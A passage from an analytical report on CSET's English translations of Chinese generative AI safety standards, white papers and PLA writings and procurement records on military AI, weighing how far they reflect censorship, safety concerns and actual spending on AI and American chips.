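The passage had little practical effect even before it was removed. None of the 31 risks involves deception, self-replication or weapons, so companies never had to write test questions about them. The removal does not prove the Chinese government lost interest in such risks, because other documents may cover them. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official texts, lists a separate AI Safety Governance Framework that first appeared in September 2024 and reached version 3.0 in September 2026.

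The 31 risks and most of the pass marks stayed the same through all four versions. The May 2024 draft moved the pass marks into an appendix marked "for reference", but the final standard put the 90% mark for answers back among the main requirements. The final version also requires companies to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, and adds rules for models that run on phones and other devices. A long appendix describes how to test each requirement, for example by searching at least 4,000 items of training data for personal information.

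The final standard took effect on November 1, 2025. It no longer includes the check on whether a company's supply of chips and software is stable, which CSET had singled out as a notable addition in February 2024. It refers companies to two companion standards for details on training data and its labeling, but CSET still could not find the final texts of those standards in December 2025.

### Censorship or safety?

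In its December 2025 Snapshot on these documents, CSET (2025) concluded that together the standards reflect the leadership's concern that generative AI could produce content the Party finds objectionable. In May 2026, CSET repeated its doubt about compliance, citing "cutthroat competition" in the industry.

The details of the tests support much of CSET's interpretation. A company's keyword list needs at least 200 terms for each violation of socialist values, 100 for each kind of discrimination, and none for copyright, privacy or the other risks. The questions a model should refuse only have to cover the first two groups. According to its introduction, the final standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilize society. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, takes a similar view of Chinese AI policy as a whole. Its *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens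 Protection of Rights* argues that China consistently promotes governance that puts the state first and limits individual rights.

But CSET's introduction to the May 2024 draft counts too much as content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It includes bullying, defamation and copyright infringement, which most governments object to and which have little to do with the Party's hold on power. Of the draft's 31 risks, 23 fall outside the group on socialist values, and even that group includes terrorism and pornography. The rules on consent, backdoors and medical uses would not be unusual in a European or American standard.

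Geopolitechs argues that Chinese regulation is moving beyond content control. It cites the 2026 ethics measures and checks on the algorithms of ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, which must let humans override the software so that it does not exploit workers. It compares the ethics reviews to the continuing supervision of medicines. This evidence shows that Chinese regulators care about more than censorship, but not whether the same is true of the generative AI standards, which are separate documents. Those standards contain real protections for privacy, copyright and security. Their most detailed tests cover political and social content, and none cover the catastrophic risks that many Western researchers mean by "AI safety".

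CSET's doubts about compliance are plausible but hard to check, because the translations show only what companies are supposed to do. The best evidence of compliance would be the companies' own test reports, but CSET's Snapshot lists none of them.

### White papers and Song-Chun Zhu

Chinese white papers can help explain where the standards came from. CSET (2023) summarizes seven that it translated, all first published between 2018 and 2022. Three are by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry. They list China's current AI standards, and some also list planned ones or describe how companies use AI in fields such as mass surveillance and logistics. The institute is listed first among the organizations that drafted the 2024 requirements, so its white papers show how some of the rules' drafters were thinking a few years earlier.

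CAICT, another think tank under the ministry, published the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI with a research arm of the online retailer JD. It recommends federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their raw data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide information about individuals. It also calls for new laws, insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. This is an early example of such caution from a Chinese government think tank. Its recommendations were not policy, however, and it predates ChatGPT by more than a year.

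Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is working toward the kind of AI that the white paper urged people to approach carefully. In January 2025, he argued that China should not copy the American reliance on ever more data and computing power. A state-run financial news site published his views, which CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

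Zhu sees the AI competition as partly a struggle over what people believe about AI. In his account, excitement about American AI drives up the value of American technology companies and creates a "confidence gap", in which people and companies elsewhere lose confidence, invest less boldly and innovate more slowly. Meanwhile, investors send their money to the United States, where it pays for more research and widens the real technological lead.

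Murphy commented that month that Zhu "sounds like a prophet". CSET's translation is dated January 29, 2025, two days after news about the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models sent American technology shares down sharply, which probably explains the remark. DeepSeek's success fits Zhu's point about confidence well but his technical argument less well, because DeepSeek had built large language models like the American ones, only at a lower cost. Other Chinese researchers shared some of Zhu's doubts, which *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a CSET report published the same month, examined. Murphy's comment was a brief reaction and does not show that he agrees with Zhu about how to build general AI.

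### Who uses these translations

The survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* drew on CSET's translation of the February 2024 requirements. The document's tests and list of drafters are more useful for this kind of research than a news summary because they show which institutions do the technical work.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, republishes some of CSET's translations. It belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory, so this is partly CSET reusing its own work. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces CSET's English as plain text, with a warning that translators' notes may be missing. That could matter here, because CSET explains its choice of "safety" in a note. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, however, uses another organization's translation of the 2021 ethics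 norms.

The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute chose CSET's translation of the norms. In *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, the institute shared the text, praised CSET's team and repeated CSET's introduction, including the warning about the lack of enforcement. In May 2026, Digital Watch used CSET's translation to report on the ethics review measures in *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. It described the draft's deadlines and categories in detail and noted that a final version already existed.

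In 2026, besides the ethics draft and the final generative AI standard, CSET has published translations of a plan for using AI in education, dated July 13, and a draft policy on improving the datasets that companies use to train AI for particular industries.

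## Military Writings and Procurement Records

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) for the kind of war it expects AI to bring. CSET has translated few military texts on the subject. It has contributed more through a series of studies that describe Chinese journal articles and purchasing records in English. Murphy co-wrote one of these studies in 2021.

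### What "intelligentized" means

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy describe three overlapping phases of Chinese military modernization. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, gave units modern vehicles and weapons. Informatization, from the 1990s, connects them through networks so that the PLA can try to win wars by controlling information. The PLA aims to complete both phases by 2027. Intelligentization adds AI and autonomous machines.

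The third phase depends on the second, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND. Modern networked weapons produce vast amounts of data, so the PLA needs AI to manage it, speed up decisions and automate some weapons. In an informatized force, a drone might send pictures to an officer, who decides what to attack. In an intelligentized force, software might pick out the target, recommend a weapon and steer a group of drones toward it. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that PLA authors expect AI and human officers to share command. Some think the change could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops.

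The term "intelligentized warfare" has no settled official definition. Bassler and Noon wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick still found no official guidance on how the PLA would fight such a war. But Mayer argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) that the *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war. The two views are compatible if the textbook is teaching material. CSIS, which has translated the textbook's chapter on deterrence, describes it as an authoritative study reference for senior officers. It therefore carries more weight than an article but less than an order telling units how to fight.

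### The military documents CSET has translated

The most specific military document in CSET's catalogue is SASTIND's *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry* (2018), a call for research proposals whose translation Murphy edited. SASTIND is a civilian agency that regulates the defense industry and funds research for the PLA. The call lists 17 key tasks and 24 more exploratory topics, including cloud-based target recognition, "intelligentized" exoskeletons, and shock protection modeled on animals. Many, such as self-repairing batteries, have little to do with AI.

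CSET introduces the list as technologies that the PLA prioritizes. But even a key task received a grant of at most 5 million yuan (about $700,000) over two or three years, so the list is better evidence of interest than of commitment. It is also incomplete, because private companies had to ask officials for the full technical requirements.

Several other translations concern military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and other resources between the armed forces and the civilian economy. CSET's *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development* sets out the national priorities for 2016 to 2020. The translators rendered the technical language in CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* word for word and summarized the rest. Tianjin officials describe in great detail the technologies they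 want and how to blunt foreign export controls, but do not explain how they will pay for any of it.

CSET's *Xianning City Action Plan for In-Depth Development of Military-Civil Fusion* shows that military-civil fusion can involve ordinary goods, since the city planned to support the military with firefighting equipment, farm produce and herbal cures. CSET notes that the Party has drastically cut back its use of the term "military-civil fusion", so a reader who searches recent plans for the phrase could wrongly conclude that the policy has ended.

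CSET's catalogue appears to contain few if any complete articles by individual PLA officers. Their writing appears mostly as translated quotations in CSET's reports. Whole texts are available elsewhere. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has translated the *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, and the US Naval War College began a series of naval translations in April 2024. The first was Zhang (2024), *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, an article that the Chinese navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, ran in a series meant to teach naval personnel about intelligent warfare.

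### One officer or a hundred articles

A single officer's article is a poor guide to what the PLA believes. In 2024, Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, about intelligent combat systems that can see, learn and think, making "instant kills" possible. In March 2025, Hu Jianxin warned in the same newspaper about AI hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. Someone who read only one of these articles might think the PLA had boundless faith in AI or was nervous about it, depending on which one they read. Wang and colleagues used both articles, among other sources.

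*PLA Daily* editors check the paper's contents against military and Party positions, according to an independent translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article the paper published in January 2025. An article that passes this check is acceptable to the Party, but the Party has not necessarily adopted its argument as doctrine.

In an earlier study, CSET argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI is developing in practice, and that critics can dismiss them as "cheap talk". Officers and engineers who write for each other have less reason to make grand promises. Their articles are not authoritative, as Bassler and Noon conceded, so researchers read many of them together. Bassler and Noon found that the articles had converged on several themes. Agreement among newspaper articles is weaker evidence than agreement among journal articles, because one editorial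 instruction can produce a dozen similar columns.

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the United States. They doubted that the PLA's networks could survive cyberattacks and jamming, and they complained about poor data, sensors, standards and testing. Some feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, or fire on China's own forces.

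Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they do not measure how widespread the worry is. Only 20 were by authors affiliated with the PLA. Another 16 were by people in the defense industry, and the rest were mostly by civilian academics or authors with no listed affiliation. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as admissions of weakness, reasoning that criticizing the PLA openly can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer may recommend better sensors simply because improvements are always useful.

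Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research concerned "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The writers they reviewed still complained about scarce data, and now also about officers who didn't understand AI. Some feared that officers would be trapped in "information cocoons", seeing only the options the software offered.

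The RAND researchers found little on escalation, weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control. They could not tell whether PLA authors were uninterested, discussed these subjects only in secret, or left them to civilians. The scarcity of material on escalation seems to conflict with Bresnick's findings, but Bresnick's sample included papers on strategic stability, while many of RAND's 16 journals cover engineering subjects such as missiles and control theory. RAND does, however, quote scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, quicker to intervene abroad.

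### What the PLA bought in 2020

Contracts are evidence of behavior, because a military presumably wants what it buys. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues started with 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of awarded equipment contracts. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", turned up 523 of them. The researchers then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched the Chinese word for "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards.

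| Use | AI contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 121 | "Drone swarm targets" for the ground force, $900,000 |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | A system for processing text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Automatic test equipment for satellites |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | Software that groups online public opinion |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulation service for a naval aviation university |
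| Command and control | 15 | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | Deep learning to detect targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | |

Most of the 273 suppliers that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified were small private companies. About two-thirds of the 166 private suppliers had opened since 2010. Only 22 of the 273 appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. The buyers were more concentrated. The largest was CASC, a state-owned aerospace company that, together with its subsidiaries, awarded 82 contracts, more than any branch of the armed forces. Because CASC is not part of the PLA, "PLA contracts" describes the sample only loosely.

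Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA wanted AI partly to weaken the American advantage in submarine warfare and to jam American sensors and communications. The contracts and the quoted military textbooks and research papers fit this interpretation. Their conclusion also states that a "plurality" of the equipment contracts concerned information operations and the electromagnetic spectrum, but that category ranks fourth in their own count, at 8%.

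The report's spending estimate also calls for caution. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, though the contracts that listed a price totaled about $49 million. Their estimate is 1.9% of an estimated $86 billion equipment budget, based on the assumption that AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts. They call the result a minimum because the costliest projects are probably secret. But the AI contracts they found averaged only $240,000, and if ordinary equipment contracts are larger, AI's share of spending would be smaller than 1.9%.

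They also judged Chinese and American spending to be roughly equal. They put American spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, it is fairer to compare Chinese spending with the sum of the two American figures. By that measure, the United States probably spent more.

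The notices also limit the analysis because they rarely describe how "intelligent" a product is, and the researchers often could not tell a self-flying drone from a remote-controlled one. Contracts for command and control gave few details, so the researchers relied partly on advertisements from companies that name the Chinese military as a partner or client. CSET published the notices as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, so anyone who reads Chinese can check how the researchers sorted them.

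### American chips

*Harnessed Lightning* describes the PLA as wholly dependent on AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. CSET reused the same purchase records for a follow-up study, *Silicon Twist*, and found 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips were designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi, and the PLA bought them through intermediaries. Ninety-seven chips is very few, so the contracts are better evidence of which chips the PLA preferred than of how much computing power it had. That preference fits the pattern in Murphy's "Chokepoints" report, in which Chinese buyers often choose foreign parts over domestic ones.

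The PLA was still asking for American chips five years later. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a PLA laboratory that requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, although the United States bans their export to China. Another unit requested time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests show that some units were willing to, but not that anyone delivered the chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot estimate the scale, and that many other requests require Chinese technology.

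They also found PLA units requesting AI models from Chinese companies. One wanted a DeepSeek model to help control groups of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted one for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so the PLA can benefit from those chips without buying any.

### Newer purchasing records

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, CSET used a larger sample of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it analyzed reported no state ownership, which supports the earlier finding about private companies. But state-owned companies and defense research institutions still made up 11 of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts.

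*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests, rather than awards, from the same two years. PLA units wanted tools to find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, and make and detect deepfakes. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting more than buying finished weapons.

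The biggest contrast with 2020 is in command and control, which made up only 4% of the contracts in *Harnessed Lightning*. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for software to help commanders make decisions, which they link to the PLA's low opinion of its own officers. According to RAND, the PLA calls this problem the "five incapables", which include failing to judge a situation or handle surprises. The PLA's interest may have grown, or it may have started publishing requests that it once kept secret. Comparing the two samples doesn't show which is true, because *Harnessed Lightning* counts purchases, while Probasco and colleagues describe requests without counting them by type.

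For the 2026 study, CSET's researchers also handled the Chinese text differently, using a language model to translate the requests and consulting the originals during their analysis. This let them work with thousands of documents. But outsiders cannot check the results as they can for *Harnessed Lightning*, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues, citing the documents' sensitivity, quote them without identifying them individually.

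None of these records shows how well the PLA's AI works. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training. They found only discussion of the concepts for faster battlefield decisions and teams of cooperating machines. In 2026, *PLA Daily* urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, citing its use in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*.

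### Use in Washington

CSET's work on military purchases has addressed Congress most directly in the debate over chips. McFaul and Bresnick argued for stronger restrictions in an article published in April 2026, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee discussed bills to tighten export controls. *Silicon Twist* had proposed controls based on the features of high-end chips. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, although it has recently loosened the rules. This does not show that CSET's findings caused the restrictions.

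There is little evidence that Congress, the Pentagon or the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, relied on *Harnessed Lightning* or CSET's military translations. Helen Toner testified to the commission on military-civil fusion when she was CSET's director of strategy, but that does not show that its members used the translations. The commission does receive other translated material. In his 2024 testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes cited an Air Force translation of a Party communiqué and *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study of Chinese articles.

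In 2026, RAND cited *Harnessed Lightning* to support its own finding that the PLA is investing in AI to predict when equipment will need repair.
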